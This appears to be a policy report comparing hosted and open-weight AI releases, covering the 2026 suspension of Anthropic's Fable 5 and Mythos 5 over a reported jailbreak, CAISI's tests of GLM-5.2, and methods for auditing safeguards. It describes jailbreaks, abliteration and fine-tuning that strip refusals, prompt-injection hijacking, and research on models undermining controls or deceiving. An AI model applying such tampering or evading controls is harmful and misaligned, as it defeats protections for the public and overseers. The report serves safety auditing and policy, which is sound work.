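| Meta (2025) | Yes: the model must not "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Yes | Yes | In effect, because existing tools form the baseline |
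| Z.AI and Concordia AI | Same outcomes, but a lower capability trigger for open weights | Yes | Yes, by four levels of attacker | Warns that small increases add up |
| EU AI Act and Code | Same duties for all systemic-risk models | Yes: "release and distribution strategy" | Yes, including fine-tuning attacks | Only for protection against theft |
| California's SB 53 | No, developers set their own | No separate test | Left to the developer | Left to the developer, but rival models don't count as public information |
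| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | No, developers set their own | No separate test | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
| China's 2023 measures | No limit on catastrophic risk | Duties fall on public services | No specific test | No specific rule |
| US export rules | No | Yes, published software is exempt | No | No |

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had no settled standard for judging safeguards when it intervened on 12 June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut off both models for everyone in response.

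The government's stated reason was national security risk. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports Lutnick's warning that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get hold of the models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relates a fuller account from David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, who said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a serious way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

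Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws Anthropic saw in a demonstration were minor and already known. The company argued that recalling models over such findings would stop almost all new releases across the industry. It still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

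One outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, supported Anthropic's description. She said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. But Anthropic had chosen to show her the report. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complained that the public could not tell whether Sacks or Anthropic was right, because the government had published neither a threshold nor a technical finding.

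### Was the standard consistent?

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser date the release to 13 June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* places its impact on the weekend of 20–21 June, and Transformer says only that the open weights came "days later". These accounts may differ partly because they refer to different events, whether the announcement, the release of the weights or the moment people noticed them. All three dates fall before the government lifted its order.

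GLM-5.2 was less capable than Mythos 5, so the government could have had a consistent reason to treat the two differently. But comparing their residual risk would also mean counting their safeguards. Suppose Fable 5 without safeguards would raise an attacker's chance of success by ten percentage points, and GLM-5.2 by only four. If 5% of attackers could get past Fable 5's safeguards, it would raise the average attacker's chance by half a point. GLM-5.2 would give nearly all of them the full four points, so in this invented example the less capable model would be about eight times as dangerous.

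The jailbreak is a clearer test because Anthropic found that other models could reproduce the attack demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which had released a version called K2.7-Code under a permissive licence. If the demonstration was the only reason for the order, the government was restricting an ability available elsewhere. Officials may instead have feared that the method would unlock much more of Mythos 5's ability, but they published no evidence that it did.

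On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether open-weight models with similar capabilities remained unrestricted. They also asked whether it had "evaluated all models against the same standard", and requested the results (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other government agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

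### How Anthropic got its models back

The department first eased the order for Mythos 5. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had put appropriate safeguards in place, and he allowed a list of organisations to use the model without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports that the permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. This was a form of vetted access in which the government approved the users.

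The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Although an executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any licensing system, the government acted much like a licensing authority for Fable 5.

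Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. Under the draft, a jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if other models could do the same work. A scale like this could have helped the government explain its decision, but it measures failures of a hosted model's safeguards and is of little use for weights that anyone can alter.

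### Why the law could reach only one model

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on a particular company immediately and without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the department had the authority to send it. The regulation the department cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, but the letter applied to foreign nationals everywhere. The essay also argues that letting people use a hosted model may not count as exporting it, because they receive only its answers and not its weights or code.

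The government could reply that people can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which makes access similar to a transfer of the technology. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its runnable version, which is possible but difficult. US rules do not treat giving the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests that dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology. Even then, the government would have to justify blocking all answers, most of which are harmless. The House had already passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators doubted the existing law covered it.

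Export law fits the weights themselves better, because anyone who receives them has the technology. But the rules exempt software once it is published. The Biden administration kept that exemption when it wrote controls for the weights of advanced models. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the benefits of publishing weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration rescinded those controls in May 2025.

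The US government had even less power over GLM-5.2. A Chinese company had developed and published it, so there was no American export to license and no American service to switch off. The government has separate powers over foreign technology that American companies use and might try to apply them to a Chinese model, but they would not remove copies in other countries or stop a criminal from using one.

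The US government could more plausibly act against an American developer before it published its weights. It might send an "is informed" letter at that stage, though the developer could argue that the right to publish protects the release. A letter could do little after publication, so existing law gives the government the most power over developers that can still fix or withdraw their models. A developer that feared such a letter would have a reason to publish sooner.

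Customers drew a similar lesson. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai marketed GLM-5.2 as a model any business could run without worrying about borders, and that the US defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open weights to "control their fate". They also say the administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Repeated restrictions like these could push users towards models with weaker safeguards, even if each one prevented some misuse.

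AKE's *China* (2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 reopened a debate in Washington in July about restricting open-weight models the way the government already restricts advanced chips. By early December 2026, that debate had not produced a federal rule against publishing weights. Beijing may act first, since it can stop a Chinese company before the company releases the weights. RANE's *China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese officials met AI companies to discuss export limits or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones.

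## How an auditor could compare two releases

Under most of these rules, developers judge their own releases, and none of the rules includes a method for comparing a hosted model with a downloadable one. Regulators still make that comparison, at least roughly, whenever they restrict one model but not another. An auditor, meaning any qualified outsider who checks a developer's safety claims, could help them do it properly, but would first need a definition of "equally safe."

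### A definition of equivalence

Two releases are equivalent for a particular kind of harm if an attacker with the same budget gains no more from one than from the other. The attacker can spend the budget in whatever way works best. That probably means jailbreaks and new accounts for a hosted model, and it means hardware and tampering for an open one. The gain is how much the release increases the attacker's chance of causing the harm, after allowing for the chance that the operator stops them first.

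If *G*(*B*) is the largest gain available for a budget of *B*, releases 1 and 2 are equivalent when *G*₁(*B*) = *G*₂(*B*) at every budget a likely attacker might have. An auditor has to check several budgets because the release that is safer at one budget may be more dangerous at another. Suppose running an open model requires a rack of specialised chips, while using an equally capable hosted model requires only an account. Someone with $50 might gain one percentage point from the hosted model and nothing from the open one, while someone with $20,000 might gain two points from the hosted model and eight from the open one. An auditor who tested only the smaller budget would wrongly conclude that the open release was safer for everyone.

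The auditor could only show that one release is at most a stated margin worse than the other, because no test can prove that two gains are exactly equal. Drug regulators do the same when they compare a new treatment with an established one.

### Why equal refusal rates are not enough

Suppose a hosted model and an open-weight model each refuse 98 out of 100 harmful requests. The auditor has only measured how well the safeguards stop an attacker who asks once and gives up. A more persistent attacker would have to find a jailbreak for the hosted model, and then another when the developer fixed the first. The same attacker could download a copy of the open-weight model that someone else had already altered to stop refusing, and get all 100 answers.

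A refusal rate also doesn't measure how useful the answers are. A model that can write a working exploit is more dangerous than one that can only give general advice, even if both refuse equally often. A hosted model that never refuses could be safer than both if it is behind a good classifier.

Relying on refusal rates could also encourage bad safeguards. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial protections. A developer can easily train a model to refuse more test questions, which can improve the published score without making the model any harder to misuse.

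### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

The US government's tests of GLM-5.2 show how difficult a fair comparison is. CAISI (2026) published the results on 17 July, a month after Z.ai released the model. The tests compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of four hosted US models (Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and GPT-5.5) and two other Chinese open-weight models.

To test for cyber misuse, CAISI wrote 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or evading a company's defences. It sent each model the requests unaltered, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 fully complied with a small share of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. CAISI also counted the expected keywords in each answer, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write something useless. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers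 less detailed.

The model behaved very differently in a second test, which used ten tasks from ExploitBench. CAISI asked each model to develop an exploit and counted how many messages it completed, up to 300, before it refused or a safeguard blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused, probably because these tasks did not state a criminal purpose. An attacker can leave out the purpose too, so the first result is little reassurance.

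Both tests were small. Even if GLM-5.2 had refused all 30 malicious requests, its true compliance rate on such requests could still have been nearly 10%. With ten tasks and no refusals, the true refusal rate could have been as high as 26%.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this test measured how readily the models answered, not how much their answers would help an attacker.

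CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack the model while it worked for someone else, for instance by hiding instructions in an email. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. An auditor should keep this result separate from the others, because protection against hijacking can remain useful after an open release. Honest users want that protection and have no reason to remove it, whereas a user may well want to remove refusals, which protect other people from the user.

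CAISI tested the hosted US models through cloud services, with the same classifiers the public faces. It downloaded the open model, GLM-5.2, and ran it on its own servers without adding any filters, as someone hosting the model privately would. This is a realistic comparison of what users get if they change nothing. But CAISI did not test any version with its refusals removed. It notes that people can remove them through "abliteration", a technique that finds the internal signal behind a model's refusals and suppresses it. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since it tested only prompting.

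A like-for-like test would give both sides the same budget and let them use it fully.

| | CAISI's safeguard tests | A like-for-like test |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Public version with its classifiers on | The same, plus account bans and monitoring |
| Open model | Downloaded version with refusals intact | Refusals removed and the model fine-tuned for the task |
| Attack | One set of requests and public jailbreaks | Anything that fits the budget |
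| Result | Compliance, detail and refusals | Progress towards the harm |

The open model's testers would have to consider many kinds of tampering. Most research has focused on fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues also list deleting parts of a model, merging it with another model and compressing it, all of which can weaken safeguards. Researchers also disagree on how to measure the resources an attack requires, with some counting training steps and others counting computing power or effort. For a comparison with a hosted model, money and hours of skilled work are probably the best units, because jailbreaking also requires both.

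Testing GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own hosted service, which CAISI did not do, would also help. Comparing the hosted and downloaded versions of the same model would show how much the release mode matters, without differences in ability affecting the result.

### AISI's five principles

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AISI, proposes a general procedure for evaluating safeguards, set out as five principles that also serve as steps in a plan. AISI also provides a template that developers can fill in. The procedure is designed to work for many kinds of threat, but some of the principles depend on the developer keeping control of the model.

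| Step | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop | Include jailbreaks | Include tampering as well |
| 2. List the safeguards | Protections against harmful use, limits on access, and maintenance | Mostly protections built into the weights |
| 3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient | Attack the whole service | Give the testers the weights |
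| 4. Plan regular reassessment | Fix or restrict the model if results get worse | Warn defenders and reconsider future releases |
| 5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient | Repeat as conditions change | Decide before release |

The first and third steps carry over fairly well. In the first, AISI wants developers to turn a rule about users, such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks", into a claim about safeguards, such as "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks". Written this way, the claim is much harder for an open-weight developer to make, because the safeguards must also stop people who ignore the licence and retrain the model. For the third step, AISI recommends having third parties either gather the evidence or check the developer's evidence.

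Open weights run into a problem as early as the second step. AISI divides safeguards into those that stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour, those that stop attackers from gaining access at all, and those that keep the first two working over time. A published model has almost no safeguards of the last two kinds.

The fourth and fifth steps assume that the developer can act on what it learns later. An open-weight developer can and should test its model again after a year, since the results may help defenders, but it must still base its decision to publish on a forecast.

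### AISI's example safety case

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the next problem, connecting test results to a decision. Clymer and colleagues, with AISI's help, wrote a safety case that makes this connection for a hypothetical hosted assistant.

Experts in the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Graders then score each answer the red team gets from zero (no help) to one (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The result is a curve for each tester showing how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours.

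Account bans would constantly interrupt this work, so Clymer and colleagues measure their effect separately. The main testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and obtain a new account, and the developer adds that time to a tester's total for each ban. If a tester worked for 20 hours and would have been banned three times, and each new account took 15 hours to obtain, the total would be 65 hours.

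The developer combines the curves and puts them into the risk calculation described earlier. It may release the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold *T*. After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, partly by searching online and buying jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimate is about to exceed *T*, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

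Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily but tested it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to rise above *T*, because attackers needed time to carry out their plans. A repair within one month would therefore come soon enough. They admit that a one-month limit would not work for a harm that needs only a few requests or a few days.

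The argument for safety then depends on three main claims:

1. The assistant cannot push risk above the threshold except by helping novices along one known route to harm.
2. Risk along that route will stay below the threshold if the safeguards remain and the developer follows its policies.
3. The safeguards will remain in place.

For open weights, the third claim fails immediately. It is based partly on evidence that nobody outside the developer is likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards, but people have already removed them from thousands of open models. The second claim also loses its support, because the developer cannot repair or restrict copies it does not control. In the simulated case, the risk would pass the threshold after three months and stay above it.

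The first claim could still hold, but it is harder to prove because an attacker might train the model to help with a route the developer never considered. The testing method is still useful, since an auditor could draw the same curve for an open model using hours spent on tampering instead of jailbreaking.

The two curves would probably have different shapes. Suppose an attacker needs five hours to get every ten answers from a hosted model, because the developer keeps fixing jailbreaks. Setting up an altered open model takes 20 hours, after which answers take no extra time. The hosted model is quicker for fewer than 40 answers, but getting 400 from it would take 200 hours, ten times as long as with the open model. Whether the two releases are equivalent can therefore depend on how much help the attacker needs, which a single average for each model would not show.

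### Applying the jailbreak severity scale to open weights

Once a hosted model is in use, an auditor also has to judge how much each new jailbreak matters. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and its partners drafted a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor adds up scores on the four axes mentioned earlier, which the draft calls capability gain (beyond existing tools), breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and records CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise, for instance if no repair is possible soon, but cannot lower.

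Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because the baseline now includes security scanners that all detect Log4Shell.

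As a thought experiment, an auditor could treat the removal of an open model's refusals as one very large jailbreak. It would get the top score for breadth, because it works on every kind of request. It would also get the top score for discoverability if altered copies were already on Hugging Face. Ease of weaponisation would be high, since users could just ask for what they wanted, though running a large model takes some skill and money. The auditor would also have a reason to raise the final level, because nobody can repair the copies.

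Almost any open model scores at or near the top on three of the four axes, so the result depends mainly on capability gain. The scale then adds little to an ordinary test of what the model can do without refusals. Because the baseline moves, the release of a more capable open model could also lower the older model's level to CJS-0, even though people could still do as much harm with the older model as before. That makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but the level doesn't measure total risk.

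The scale has no axis for how long a problem lasts, and duration matters a great deal when comparing release modes. Suppose that each level is four times as serious as the one below, and that harm builds up steadily. A two-year CJS-2 problem in an open model would then do 6.5 times as much total harm as a one-week CJS-4 jailbreak of a hosted model, because it is a sixteenth as serious at any moment but lasts 104 times as long. An auditor could use the scale for both releases by recording the expected duration alongside the level.

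### A comparison in numbers

The earlier formula for residual risk brings these pieces together:

*R* = *N* × *b* × (1 − *d*) × *g* × *h*

Suppose 200 people a year would attempt a certain attack with either release. A hosted model's safeguards let 5% of them through (*b* = 0.05), and monitoring stops 60% of those in time (*d* = 0.6). That leaves 200 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 4 attackers who get the model's help without being stopped. With an open model, 90% remove or avoid the safeguards (*b* = 0.9) and nobody monitors them (*d* = 0), which leaves 180.

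The two releases would carry equal risk if the open model's *g* × *h* (the help it gives each attacker multiplied by the harm from each successful attack) were 1/45 of the hosted model's, or about 2%.

Real differences in ability between leading models are much smaller than that. In CAISI's capability tests, which ran with the hosted models' classifiers off, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. If those scores were proportional to *g*, GLM-5.2 would give each attacker a little over half as much help as Opus 4.8. With the invented values of *b* and *d*, it would still carry about 25 times the risk. Their risks would be equal only if about half of all attackers could use Opus 4.8 unhindered.

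However, the figure of 45 is sensitive to the hosted model's safeguards. The next table changes only those safeguards and keeps the open release at 180 unhindered attackers.

| Share who get past the hosted safeguards (*b*) | Share of those stopped by monitoring (*d*) | Unhindered attackers | How many times smaller the open model's *g* × *h* must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 0.8 | 225 |
| 5% | 90% | 1 | 180 |
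| 5% | 60% | 4 | 45 |
| 5% | 0% | 10 | 18 |
| 20% | 60% | 16 | 11 |
| 50% | 60% | 40 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 100 | 1.8 |

An auditor would have trouble telling some of these rows apart. If one of 20 testers got past the hosted safeguards, the best estimate of *b* would be 5%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. With *d* at 60%, the ratio could then range from 9 to about 1,800.

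Monitoring is even harder to test, because the people who get past a classifier are probably better than average at avoiding detection. If monitoring catches 60% of ordinary misusers but only 20% of those who get past the classifier, 8 attackers go undetected instead of 4, and the ratio falls to 22.5.

Uncertainty about the open model's *b* matters much less, because the ratio would stay between 35 and 50 for any value from 0.7 to 1. An auditor with limited time should therefore spend most of the safeguard review on the hosted model. An open model with strong tamper resistance is the exception. If that protection lowered *b* to 0.3, 60 attackers would remain and the ratio would be 15.

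The assumption that both releases attract 200 attackers could also be wrong. If 100 attackers tried the hosted model and 300 chose the open one because nobody was watching, 2 would be unhindered on the hosted model and 270 on the open one. The open release would then carry 135 times the risk if the models were otherwise equally dangerous. The definition of equivalence would still hold, because it is about what one attacker gains, but a regulator concerned with total harm also needs to know how many attackers each release will attract.

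### What an auditor has to see

An outsider with an ordinary account can estimate how often a hosted model refuses or blocks a request, but little else in the formula.

| Evidence | What it helps to estimate | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version without safeguards | *g* | Only the developer can provide it | The auditor can make one from the weights |
| Classifier settings and what triggers them | *b* | The developer has them | Of no use, since users can remove the classifiers |
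| Logs, bans and response times | *d* and part of *N* | The developer has them | Nobody has complete records |
| Records of what the developer filtered from the training data | *b* and *g* | Useful | Essential if the developer relies on filtering |

A developer could make classifier settings stricter during an audit and relax them afterwards, so the auditor should record the exact settings and check later that they are still in use. The auditor can use logs to measure how long the developer took to act on past warnings, which is better evidence about *d* than a written policy.

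CAISI had some of this access, since it tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. The trained refusals remained, so even these tests may have understated what the models could do.

Auditing an open model is easier in one respect, because anyone can examine the published weights without the developer's permission. But an auditor who is supposed to influence the release decision needs private access before the weights are published, and enough computing power to attempt serious tampering.

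### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first such arrangement in September. Accenture, a consulting firm, will test models and their safeguards, and it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

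In October Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to examine this material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but has no veto over their conclusions.

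OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

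OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Its rules prevent Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo may still tell readers what it could not assess and how redactions affect its conclusions. An auditor comparing two releases would need to do the same.

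These evaluators can see much of the evidence in the table, but OpenAI's first assessments mainly cover how models behave during training and use inside the company. Those risks are important, but measuring them will not show how many outside attackers get past a classifier. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is more relevant to that question because it explicitly includes safeguard tests. METR works with both companies, so it may be best placed to run the same test on both developers' hosted models.

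Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses risks that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. This argument applies strongly to hosted access, where *d* depends on what staff do after a warning. For open weights, the procedures that matter most come before publication, and an embedded evaluator could check whether the developer attempted the tampering it describes.

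Access alone does not make two audits comparable. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers expertise and repeatable tests important too. If one team spends a month attacking a hosted model and another spends three days tampering with an open one, the results will reflect the difference in effort. A fair comparison would use the same tasks, the same spending limits and, ideally, the same attackers for both models.

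### How long a finding stays valid

A finding about a hosted model applies to a particular set of safeguards on a particular date. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers at least twice in the three months after launch, and each change could have made an earlier estimate of *b* too high or too low. New jailbreaks can also make a finding out of date, even if the developer changes nothing. If serious jailbreaks appeared at random, on average once every four months, the chance of at least one would be 22% within a month of the audit and 78% within six months.

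A regulator can rely for much longer on evidence that an open model is dangerous than on evidence that it is safe, even though the model's weights do not change. If testers show that an altered model can write a certain kind of exploit, that will remain true for as long as copies exist, but if they try and fail, someone may later succeed with a better method.

Comparisons become outdated fastest, because they also depend on other models. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had overtaken it by the end of August.

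An audit report should state when its conclusions expire. For a hosted model, the auditor could require a new test after any major change to the classifiers, any serious jailbreak or a fixed number of months, whichever comes first. A developer that missed the deadline would have to restrict the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot restrict copies already in circulation, so the auditor would have to state before release how much attack methods could improve without the model exceeding the risk limit.
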